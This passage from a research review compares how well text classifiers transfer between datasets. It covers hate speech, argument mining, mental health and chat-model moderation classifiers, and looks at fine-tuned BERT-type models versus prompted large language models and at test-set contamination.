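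A classifier may also learn about only some of the groups that its label appears to cover. Bourgeade and colleagues tested T5 on tweets that expressed hatred indirectly, through stereotypes or irony for example. The table shows the percentage it recognised after training on different data:

| Group attacked | Founta | Four datasets about women | HatEval (immigrants) | Waseem (racism) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
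| Muslims | 81.9 | 1.1 | 70.0 | 40.0 |
| Black people | 78.6 | 2.8 | 52.4 | 2.4 |
| Immigrants and refugees | 47.4 | 2.5 | 66.5 | 1.3 |
| Gender groups | 41.4 | 32.8 | 25.9 | 5.2 |

The model trained on Waseem's "racism" label recognised 40% of the indirect attacks on Muslims but almost none of those on Black people or immigrants. The figures for gender are less certain because that group has only 58 tweets. Every tweet in this test is hateful, so a classifier could score well just by flagging a lot of tweets.

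Some indirect hate may be undetectable from the text alone. One of the tweets T5 missed was little more than "bless your heart", which annotators had read as implying that women are stupid. More pretraining or more labelled tweets would not supply the conversation around the tweet.

In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of the group attacked from that of the dataset. They built collections of hate speech against ten groups, including women, Muslims and Arabs, and white people. Each collection drew equal amounts of hate speech from four datasets, and 30% of its posts were hateful. They then fine-tuned DistilBERT five times on each collection and averaged the results.

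F1 on the hateful class was often above 70 when the training and test posts attacked the same group, and often below 40 when they attacked different groups. If 30% of the posts were hateful, flagging every post would give an F1 of 46. Classifiers transferred better within a broad category, such as race or religion, than between categories, and transferred especially badly from race or religion to gender and sexuality. Some of the differences between groups could be due to the size of the training sets, which ranged from about 1,800 posts for Christians to about 28,000 for women.

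Yoder and colleagues also trained a logistic regression model on word counts. It scored at least 10 points lower than DistilBERT but showed a similar pattern across groups. Pretraining therefore raised the scores, but they still depended on which group was attacked.

Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz reached a more hopeful result in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022). They collected 100,000 English tweets and 100,000 Turkish ones, divided equally among religion, gender, race, politics and sports, and had the same pool of annotators label them all under the same guidelines. They measured transfer as

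recovery = score on the target topic after training on another topic / score after training on the target topic

BERT trained and tested on English tweets about gender scored 0.799. When trained on tweets about religion instead, it recovered 92% of that score. The average recovery was 96% in English and 92% in Turkish.

These percentages partly reflect the metric, a weighted F1 in which common classes count for more. Only 7% of the English tweets are hateful, so a model could miss many of them with little effect on its score. Even a BERT model fine-tuned on another team's dataset, HateXplain, scored 0.769 on the English tweets, which is 94% of the score of a BERT model trained on them. But a bag-of-words model trained on the same tweets scored slightly higher, at 0.779. The Turkish result is more convincing because 28% of the Turkish tweets are hateful.

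The definition of hate may also have made transfer easier. Toraman and colleagues required a tweet to target people, threaten them or call for harm because of an identifying trait. Threats may use similar words whatever the topic. Their result suggests that a change of topic hurts transfer less when the collection method and labelling rules stay the same. It doesn't contradict the poor transfer that Yoder and colleagues found for the hateful class.

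### How the share of abusive posts changes the score

Studies disagree about whether a source dataset with more abusive examples produces a classifier that transfers better. Swamy and colleagues found that it does. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko found almost no effect on macro-F1, which was 0.896 when they trained BERT on equal numbers of toxic and normal comments and 0.899 when normal comments outnumbered toxic ones by about ten to one.

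The overall score stayed the same because two changes cancelled out. Adding normal comments to the training data made BERT flag fewer tweets, so its true-positive rate (recall on abusive tweets) fell while its true-negative rate (the share of normal tweets it did not flag) rose. Recall fell slightly on Founta's abusive tweets but sharply on the hateful, racist and sexist ones.

Which effect matters more depends on how much abuse the target dataset contains. Consider two invented classifiers:

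| Invented data | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Macro-F1 when 50% of posts are abusive | Macro-F1 when 5% are abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on few abusive posts | 70% | 98% | 83.7 | 82.8 |
| Trained on many abusive posts | 90% | 90% | 90.0 | 70.9 |

The second classifier scores 6.3 points higher than the first on the first target dataset and 11.9 points lower on the other, although neither classifier has changed. This may explain the conflicting findings. More than three-quarters of the tweets in Davidson's dataset are offensive, so Swamy and colleagues' classifiers would have benefited there from flagging more tweets.

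Abuse is much rarer on real platforms than in any of these datasets. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's classifier caught 94% of Founta's abusive tweets and wrongly flagged 4% of the normal ones. Among 10,000 tweets of which 100 were abusive, it would catch 94 and wrongly flag 396, so only 19% of its flags would be correct. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko recommend reporting results for each class separately, since the acceptable balance depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

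Adding training data did not help when its composition stayed the same. BERT trained on 30,000 Wikipedia comments, half of them toxic, did no better on tweets than BERT trained on 10,000. But removing the normal comments on Wikipedia-specific topics, which were more than half of the normal comments, improved accuracy on every class of tweet, from 35% to 40% on racist tweets, from 26% to 30% on sexist tweets, and from 96% to 97% on normal tweets. Performance on Wikipedia comments stayed the same.

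BERT seems to have partly learned to associate normal comments with talk of editing. When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained it only on Wikipedia-specific topics, it wrongly flagged many ordinary tweets, which never mention those topics. Removing training comments on those topics corrects a sampling problem, but a classifier that still misses 70% of sexist tweets also needs different labels or examples.

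### Training on several datasets at once

If each dataset covers only some topics, an obvious remedy is to combine them. Antypas and Camacho-Collados compared three ways of training a hate speech classifier: on the best single dataset for that model, on a mixture of the same size drawn from all the datasets, and on all 58,213 training tweets. Besides BERT, RoBERTa and an SVM, they used BERTweet and TimeLMs, two transformers pretrained on tweets. These are the average macro-F1 scores on 12 test sets:

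| | Best single dataset | Mixture of the same size | All training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.2 | 61.4 | 67.9 |
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 62.8 | 69.7 |
| TimeLMs | 61.0 | 64.0 | 70.7 |
| BERTweet | 58.3 | 68.6 | 70.1 |
| SVM | 49.6 | 62.2 | 62.3 |

An SVM trained on all the data scored higher on average than any of the transformers trained on its best single dataset, so the choice of training data could outweigh the benefit of pretraining. The SVM's averages here are calculated from its scores on the individual test sets, because the published averages don't match those scores.

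Training on a mixture of datasets raises average scores even when the training set stays the same size, but the averages overstate the benefit of variety. Much of the gain comes from the dataset on prejudice against East Asians, where 97% of the test tweets are hateful and no transformer trained on its best single dataset scored above 20. Without that test set, the same-size mixture has no advantage over the single dataset for RoBERTa (63.6 against 63.9) or TimeLMs (65.4 against 65.7), though it still helps BERT by about 2 points, BERTweet by 7.5 and the SVM by 9. Training on all the data still helps every model.

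The mixtures also had equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful tweets, while the single datasets did not, so controlling for size doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of class balance. The mixtures included training tweets from the same datasets as the test tweets, so the table shows that one classifier can handle many datasets it was trained on, but doesn't show that it will handle a new one.

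To test models on unfamiliar data, Antypas and Camacho-Collados collected 171 new tweets posted on International Women's Day and on a day against homophobia. All five models scored highest when trained on the same-size mixture, with scores between 59 and 78. They scored between 47 and 64 when trained on all the data, and between 51 and 59 when trained on one dataset. The mixture's equal class sizes may have helped more than its variety did, since only 29% of the full data was hateful. Only 20 of the new tweets were hateful, so each one changes the share of hate caught by five points.

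Training on a mix of datasets can correct some mistakes. TimeLMs trained only on HateXplain classified a birthday greeting as sexist because the greeting used two insults affectionately. The model classified it correctly when trained on all the datasets, perhaps because it had seen more examples of insults used in a friendly way.

Training on a mix of datasets isn't always better than training on the best one alone. On the six datasets about women, race and immigration in Bourgeade and colleagues' study, RoBERTa averaged 54.0 when trained on Davidson, 60.0 when trained on Founta and 60.2 when trained on both. Combining the two avoided the risk of choosing the worse dataset but barely improved on the better one. T5 recognised 81.9% of indirect attacks on Muslims when trained on Founta alone, but only 56.7% when trained on both.

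### Failures in other tasks

Argument mining has the same problem with definitions, since some datasets count any claim as an argument and others require evidence or reasoning. Feger and colleagues compared 17 datasets, using the best of four transformers for each pair of training and test sets. The average macro-F1 was 0.79 when both came from the same dataset. When they came from different datasets, 97% of the scores were below that average and 62% were below 0.65. These scores are slightly too high because the researchers chose the models' settings using labelled examples from the target dataset.

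Models trained on one dataset scored 0.96 on its own test examples, the highest such score of any dataset, but at most 0.63 on the other datasets, making it one of the worst sources of training data for them. Its creators had labelled online debate posts using a few markers such as "so", "if" and "but", which a classifier could detect.

To find out what the other classifiers had learned, Feger and colleagues removed function words, punctuation and connecting words such as "because". This removed about half the words in each sentence, and the rest mostly indicated the topic. Averaged over all pairs of datasets, RoBERTa's score did not change, and BERT's and DistilBERT's fell by no more than 0.02. The score of WRAP, which has extra pretraining for argument mining, fell by 0.05. The three standard models had apparently relied mainly on words about the topic rather than on the structure of an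 argument.

The study is also a cleaner test of mixing datasets than the one in hate speech. When Feger and colleagues trained on 16 datasets and tested on the remaining one, BERT averaged 0.64, compared with 0.58 across all the single-dataset experiments. RoBERTa's average rose from 0.57 to 0.65. Part of the improvement may come from having 16 times as many training sentences. The study didn't include an older model, so it can't show whether pretraining reduced the failures.

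A study of software developers' conversations does include one. Arkoh, Feitosa and Assunção (2026), in *Where are the Hidden Gems?*, fine-tuned transformers to recognise discussions of software design on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. They tested them there and on three other datasets: a mixture of material from the code-sharing site GitHub, GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to code), and code comments. The scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Each figure is for the best model of its type:

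| | Stack Overflow | GitHub mixture | Pull requests | Code comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers, mostly linear | 0.881 | 0.632 | 0.513 | 0.505 |
| Transformers | 0.958 | 0.872 | 0.645 | 0.607 |

The transformers' lead was larger on all three new datasets than on Stack Overflow, and their scores dropped less. In the earlier study, however, a linear SVM reached 0.798 on the GitHub mixture after researchers inserted similar words from the training data into the test texts. The transformers' lead over that score is 0.074, about the same as their lead on Stack Overflow.

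On pull requests and code comments, the transformers were still not much better than guessing. Arkoh and colleagues attribute this to different definitions of design. The pull-request annotators looked for speculation or reasons given for a choice, while the code-comment annotators looked for problems such as misplaced code and temporary fixes.

Even larger drops appear in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* by Pall and Yadav (2026). They fine-tuned transformers to sort posts into normal, depression, anxiety and stress, and tested them on comments from Reddit and on tweets. These are the ranges for the three models that had not been trained on the Reddit dataset beforehand:

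| | Source dataset | Reddit | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.983–0.987 | 0.637–0.685 | 0.596–0.611 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.862–0.883 | 0.303–0.332 | 0.284–0.317 |

A classifier that always answered "normal" would get a macro-F1 of 0.22 on Reddit. But the target datasets were labelled for emotion, not mental health. Pall and Yadav treated sadness as depression, fear as anxiety and anger as stress, so a classifier would be marked wrong for correctly judging that an angry comment was no sign of a mental health problem.

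They argue that this relabelling did not cause the failure, because AUC still fell by 30% to 39% when they merged the three conditions and asked only whether a post was normal. But merging the conditions doesn't solve the problem, since ordinary anger still counts as a sign of poor mental health. The texts also differed in length, averaging 118 words in the source, 14 on Reddit and 19 on Twitter.

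Further fine-tuning on a small number of labelled examples from the target dataset (625 Reddit comments or 286 tweets) raised AUC by an average of 0.216, in a single run for each model. The largest gain, from 0.611 to 0.961 on Twitter, was for a model previously trained to recognise emotions. This suggests that the original classifiers failed partly because they had learned a different task. The study included no model without pretraining.

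### Moderation classifiers for chat models

Developers often run a separate classifier alongside a chat model to flag unsafe requests and replies. Many of these classifiers are language models with far more pretraining than BERT, yet they have similar problems with unfamiliar datasets.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes classifiers that detect malicious prompts from the internal activations of four language models. In the usual test, the held-out examples came from the same mix of 18 datasets as the training examples. In a stricter test, all the examples from one dataset were held out. AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower on the stricter test, and the accuracy gap for individual datasets ranged from 1 to 25 points.

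Between 28% and 44% of the features that mattered most to the classifiers were shortcuts tied to particular datasets. Another classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Large-scale pretraining did not stop the classifiers from using these shortcuts, much as it did not stop BERT from associating normal comments with Wikipedia editing.

Definitions of harm vary across datasets and companies. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combines nine safety datasets that used different names for similar violations. Simply matching the categories introduced errors, so the researchers relabelled the whole collection. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that different companies, and even different products within one company, need different rules. A classifier with fixed categories can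 therefore block too much on one service and too little on another.

Classifiers can fail even when only the strictness of the rules changes. *FlexGuard* (2026) reports that the score of Qwen3Guard, a widely used moderation model, fell by 19.2% on user prompts when the definition of harm changed from strict to loose. FlexGuard instead gives each text a risk score, so the operator can move the cut-off to suit the rules. Moving the cut-off can correct for a difference in strictness, but not for a disagreement about which of two posts is worse.

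Specialised moderation models also have trouble with new formats. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that PolicyGuard-4B did well at checking behaviour against written policies but failed on ATBench, a test involving AI agents. AgentDoG-4B showed the opposite pattern. UniGuard's own small model was trained to handle several formats. On three tests with unfamiliar formats, it scored an average of 45 F1 points higher than a general moderation model of the same size.

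## Do large language models transfer better than fine-tuned BERT-type classifiers?

Large language models usually transfer better. When researchers fine-tune recent large language models and BERT on the same source dataset, the large models tend to score higher on other datasets, often by a wider margin than on the source. A large model given only a written description of the task also often outperforms a BERT classifier trained on another dataset, though it usually does worse than a classifier trained on the target dataset's labels. Some of its success may come from test texts that were in its training data.

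These results, like RoBERTa's earlier lead over BERT, fit the prediction that models pretrained on far more text should transfer better. But large language models also have many more parameters than BERT, and their developers usually train them to follow instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra text.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

Developers can fine-tune a large language model on a source dataset much as they would BERT. To save memory, they often use LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small number of added ones. Like a fine-tuned BERT, the resulting classifier has a generalisation gap and can learn spurious correlations.

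The alternative is prompting, in which the developer writes an instruction such as "Is this post hate speech? Answer yes or no", adds the post, and compares the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. There is no source dataset, so there is no source score and no generalisation gap in the usual sense. If the model scores 75 on one dataset and 60 on another, the 15-point difference is not a loss from transfer. The target drop can still be measured, because it compares the model with a classifier trained on the target dataset.

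A prompted model can't pick up the quirks of a source dataset, but it can still apply a label differently from the target dataset's annotators, for instance if the prompt leaves out one of their rules.

Developers can also put a few labelled examples in the prompt. If these come from a different dataset than the text being classified, the usual drop in accuracy can return. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), the examples came from one film-review dataset and the test reviews from another. The smaller models' accuracy fell by up to 36%, while the two largest scored 90% or more.

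### Fine-tuning both on the same source dataset

The most direct recent comparison is by Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*. They fine-tuned BERT-type models and eight large language models on each of three hate speech datasets: Measuring Hate Speech, HateXplain and Stormfront, which comes from a white supremacist forum. They tested each model on the other two datasets, on a small dataset called ETHOS, and on HateCheck, a set of sentences written to expose particular weaknesses. The table shows AUCs, with the target scores averaged over the four datasets:

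| | Measuring Hate Speech: source | Targets | HateXplain: source | Targets | Stormfront: source | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.869 | 0.742 | 0.866 | 0.688 | 0.845 | 0.665 |
| RoBERTa | 0.872 | 0.738 | 0.873 | 0.709 | 0.890 | 0.751 |
| ModernBERT | 0.877 | 0.751 | 0.859 | 0.680 | 0.856 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.894 | 0.851 | 0.911 | 0.788 | 0.927 | 0.789 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.928 | 0.861 | 0.937 | 0.872 |
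| Mistral 24B | 0.912 | 0.910 | 0.924 | 0.658 | 0.934 | 0.809 |

After training on Measuring Hate Speech, Gemma 3 12B led BERT by 0.045 on the source and 0.154 on the targets. Part of the lead on the targets comes from HateCheck, where BERT did especially badly (0.663, against 0.964 for Gemma). Without HateCheck, Gemma's lead on the targets is 0.105, still more than twice its lead on the source.

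The exception is Mistral 24B trained on HateXplain. It scored 0.924 on HateXplain but averaged only 0.658 on the targets, below all three BERT-type models in the table, and was close to guessing on HateCheck. Girón and colleagues report one score per model, so a second run might not have failed in the same way. They also tested DeBERTa, but its AUC on HateXplain's test set was 0.149, far below guessing, which suggests something went wrong in training or scoring.

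These results only partly support the idea that better transfer comes from more pretraining text. ModernBERT transferred no better than RoBERTa overall, despite being pretrained on about 2 trillion tokens, far more than BERT or RoBERTa. Llama 3 1B has roughly ten times as many parameters as BERT, so its advantage could come from its size, or from having enough capacity to use the extra text. Among the large models, though, more parameters did not reliably help. After training on HateXplain, a version of Gemma 3 with only 4 billion parameters had the best average on the targets (0.884).

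An earlier study, *LLMs and Finetuning*, reported much better transfer, but its models are dated and its design makes the scores hard to trust. It tested LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, both from 2023, on nine hate speech datasets. The experimenters used each model to turn posts into vectors, then trained a small classifier on 2,000 posts from one dataset and tested it on the others. The best F1 for each target dataset ranged from 0.952 to 1.0.

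However, the experimenters had first fine-tuned the language models on 1,000 labelled examples from every dataset, including the targets, so these were not tests on unfamiliar data. They also suspected that the OLID and SOLID datasets, where scores reached 0.999 and 1.0, were in the models' pretraining text. In addition, they fed posts to the models in a format that included a field for the answer. If that field held the correct label during testing, the small classifier could have read it.

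Class imbalance may have raised the scores too. If the reported F1 was weighted by class size, a classifier that labelled every post non-hateful would score 0.97 on one of the datasets.

### Prompted models on exam questions

Bloom's taxonomy sorts exam questions into six levels by the kind of thinking they require, from remembering a fact to creating something new. Teachers often disagree about the level of a question. Faraji, Molavi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification*, compared an SVM, BERT and two prompted models on five datasets with 4,179 questions in total. They trained the SVM and BERT on each dataset in turn and tested them on the other four. The table shows the average weighted F1:

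| | Same dataset | Other datasets | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| BERT | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, no examples | – | 0.74 | – |
| GPT-5-mini, no examples | – | 0.71 | – |

BERT's average drop was slightly larger than the SVM's, and its lead shrank from 7 points on the source datasets to about 3 on the others. Much of this is due to one dataset of 126 questions, which left only about 100 for training. BERT models trained on it averaged 0.38 on the other datasets, while the SVM averaged 0.50. Without the four transfers from that dataset, BERT's lead on the other datasets is 7 points and the two drops are nearly equal. This resembles the misogyny study, in which BERT scored higher than the SVM on new datasets but its scores did not drop less.

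GPT-5 scored between 0.71 and 0.76 on the five datasets without seeing any examples from them. It scored higher than BERT in 19 of the 20 transfers. The exception was BERT trained on Sangodiah and tested on Gani, which scored 0.76 to GPT-5's 0.75. But GPT-5 was about 9 points behind BERT models trained and tested on the same dataset.

Faraji and colleagues got higher scores, between 0.76 and 0.84, with a prompt that included example questions and typical verbs for each level. These scores aren't comparable with BERT's cross-dataset scores, because experts had chosen the examples and verbs from the target dataset. The prompt contained up to ten examples per level, and the models classified every question in the dataset, apparently including the examples. Up to 60 of the 126 questions in the smallest dataset could therefore have been in the prompt with their answers.

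### Prompted models on hate speech

In hate speech detection, a prompted large language model can also far outperform a BERT model trained on another dataset. *Self-Train, Then Buy* compares the two on all six transfers among Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain. BERT's AUC on the target datasets averaged 0.672. Llama 3 8B, prompted with one hateful and one non-hateful example from outside the three datasets, averaged 0.874 and beat BERT in all six transfers.

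BERT's low scores were mostly due to what it had been trained on, since the same network did much better on these targets after further fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on the labels that Llama had assigned with high confidence raised its average to 0.861, without any human labels from the target. Using 2,000 human-labelled target posts instead raised it to 0.891, above Llama's average.

The experimenters also prompted two versions of OLMo, a language model whose training data is public. OLMo-7B averaged 0.873, but OLMo-1B averaged only 0.654 and did worse than the source-trained BERT in five of the six transfers. Both OLMo models were pretrained on the same text, which is far larger in volume than BERT's, so a large amount of pretraining text is not enough to make prompting work. OLMo-7B's success may be due to its size or its instruction training, both of which differed from OLMo-1B's.

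Prompting had a smaller advantage in the tests by Girón and colleagues. Prompted Gemma 3 12B averaged 0.791, 0.799 and 0.762 on the sets of target datasets in the table above. It scored 0.05 to 0.11 higher than BERT, but only 0.01 higher than the RoBERTa model trained on Stormfront.

### Is it better to avoid a source dataset altogether?

Prompting might transfer well because the model never learns a source dataset's shortcuts. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) supports this idea. Prompted models did better on new question-answering datasets than fine-tuned models with the same score on SQuAD, so they had higher effective robustness. Full fine-tuning gave the best scores on SQuAD itself.

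However, many early studies compared a large prompted model with a much smaller fine-tuned one. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) used the same models and the same number of examples for prompting and fine-tuning, and found that fine-tuned models can generalise well to challenging new datasets. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) had a similar result with artificial languages. Fine-tuning usually did better than examples in the prompt on the language being learned, and the two methods were almost equal on languages increasingly different from it.

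Fine-tuning a large model on one hate speech dataset usually improves its results on others. Gemma 3 12B's average scores on the target datasets were 0.06 to 0.11 higher after fine-tuning on one source dataset than with a plain prompt. Large models' advantage over BERT therefore isn't limited to models used without fine-tuning.

Training on many datasets helps too, as Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) found in *From Specialization to Generalization*. They combined 36 English hate speech datasets and wrote an instruction for each task, so that one model could learn all of them. They tested Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets. With prompting alone it averaged 50.4. Training it only on the other datasets raised the average to 56.4. Most of the gain came from adding the tested dataset's own training examples, which raised the average to 70.3.

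Training of this kind can also make a model less responsive to its instructions. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained models on many classification tasks, each with its own prompt. This improved performance on related tasks the models had not seen, but the models could fail to follow a completely new prompt when the texts came from a familiar domain. Adding general instruction-following examples to the training data reduced the problem.

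### What a prompt leaves out

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested how often a prompt can replace a trained classifier. They ran Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer, on 46 English test sets from recent papers. They gave Jev the papers' label definitions but no labelled examples. Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 test sets, but on only four of the 38 where that method had been trained on the paper's labels. Models from Cloudflare, Microsoft and OpenAI, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, mostly succeeded and failed on the same test sets.

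The most common reason for Jev's failures was a labelling rule that isn't clear from the label's name. In one hate speech dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label in its literal sense, to 85 posts, while the annotators applied it to 150.

Labelled examples can teach such rules. On 13 tasks where Jev had fallen short, Šuppa and Kopčan fine-tuned other models on 500 labelled examples, plus others for choosing settings. RoBERTa or DeBERTa typically closed 59% of the gap between Jev and the published method, while Qwen3.8-27B, a large language model, closed 97%. Large models can therefore also make better use of a small target dataset, although each model was trained and tested on the same dataset.

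Disagreements over hate speech labels are often about how strict to be. When Llama 3 labelled HateXplain posts with high confidence, 35.2% of its labels differed from the annotators', and in 99% of those cases it had flagged a post that they had not counted as hate speech. On the Davidson dataset, only 7.3% of its high-confidence labels differed from the annotators'.

A prompted model's score can also change a lot depending on how experimenters treat borderline posts. Llama 3 8B scored 0.877 on HateXplain in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, which left out posts that most annotators had called merely offensive. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.562 when Girón and colleagues tested it with HateXplain's labels merged into two classes. The prompts also differed, but how well a prompted model appears to transfer to HateXplain clearly depends on the test setup.

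More specific questions can help. Girón and colleagues asked the models ten questions about each post, such as whether it dehumanised a group or wished its members harm. They then trained a small decision tree on labels from other datasets to combine the answers. This raised Gemma 3 12B's AUC on HateXplain from 0.662 to 0.831. The model could evidently recognise many of the features that mattered to the annotators, but the plain question about hate speech did not specify how to weigh them.

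When a developer has plenty of labelled examples from the target dataset, a small model may still be the better choice. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that BERT, trained and tested on the same dataset, reached a macro-F1 of 99.40 there, while the best prompted model, Claude 4.5, reached 98.83. In another of the paper's tests, a million requests cost $5.73 to $10.44 with BERT-type models and $276 to $1,272 with prompted ones.

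### Could the model have seen the test before?

Large language models learn from text across the internet, which can include public test sets. If a test post was in the pretraining text, the model may recall it. This problem, called contamination, means that an apparently successful transfer may be partly memory.

Edman and colleagues think it highly likely that large language models were trained on posts from most hate speech datasets, which come from public social media. They find it harder to assess whether the training data also included the labels. Training on a post without its label doesn't reveal the answer, although it may make the language more familiar. Some BERT-type systems have had the same help, because their developers pretrained them further on unlabelled text for the task.

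The simplest check is to search the pretraining text for long runs of words from the test set. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that the search for GPT-3 looked for runs of 13 words, and notes that this method requires access to the pretraining text and can miss rephrased copies. Rephrased copies matter because experiments described in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) found that even altered test examples can raise scores almost as much as clean examples from the same domain.

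When the pretraining text is secret, researchers can check whether the model predicts the test texts suspiciously well. But *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which such signals barely separated texts in modern models' training data from other texts. A better check is to test the model on material written after its training ended. GPT-4's performance fell sharply on newer competition problems of medium or high difficulty, which suggests that it had memorised some of the older ones. Researchers can also deliberately add test data to a model's pretraining text and measure the effect, as in the experiments reviewed in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026).

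OLMo provides the best evidence on hate speech, because its pretraining text is public. Between a third and three-fifths of the test posts in *Self-Train, Then Buy* were in that text. The paper also tested OLMo-7B on another dataset, ToxiGen, after removing every example that a search had matched to the pretraining text. The model scored 0.870, close to its average of 0.873 on the original datasets. This shows that it can do well without having seen the exact texts, but not how much contamination had helped on the original datasets. OLMo-1B's low scores show that having the posts in the pretraining text isn't enough for a high score, though larger models do memorise more.

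Contamination can't explain the cases where prompted models do badly. GPT-5-mini scored 40.8 on HateXplain's three original labels in the tests by Edman and colleagues, while the best published BERT system scored 69.9. If GPT-5-mini had memorised the labels, it should have done much better.

Contamination is a greater risk for the exam-question results. Four of the five datasets came from papers published between 2012 and 2023, GPT-5's training text is secret, and Faraji and colleagues did not test for contamination. Even so, contamination would have to account for about 20 points of GPT-5's average score of 74 to eliminate its lead over BERT models trained on other datasets. A much smaller effect could make GPT-5 look closer than it is to BERT models trained on the target dataset, which score only 9 points higher.
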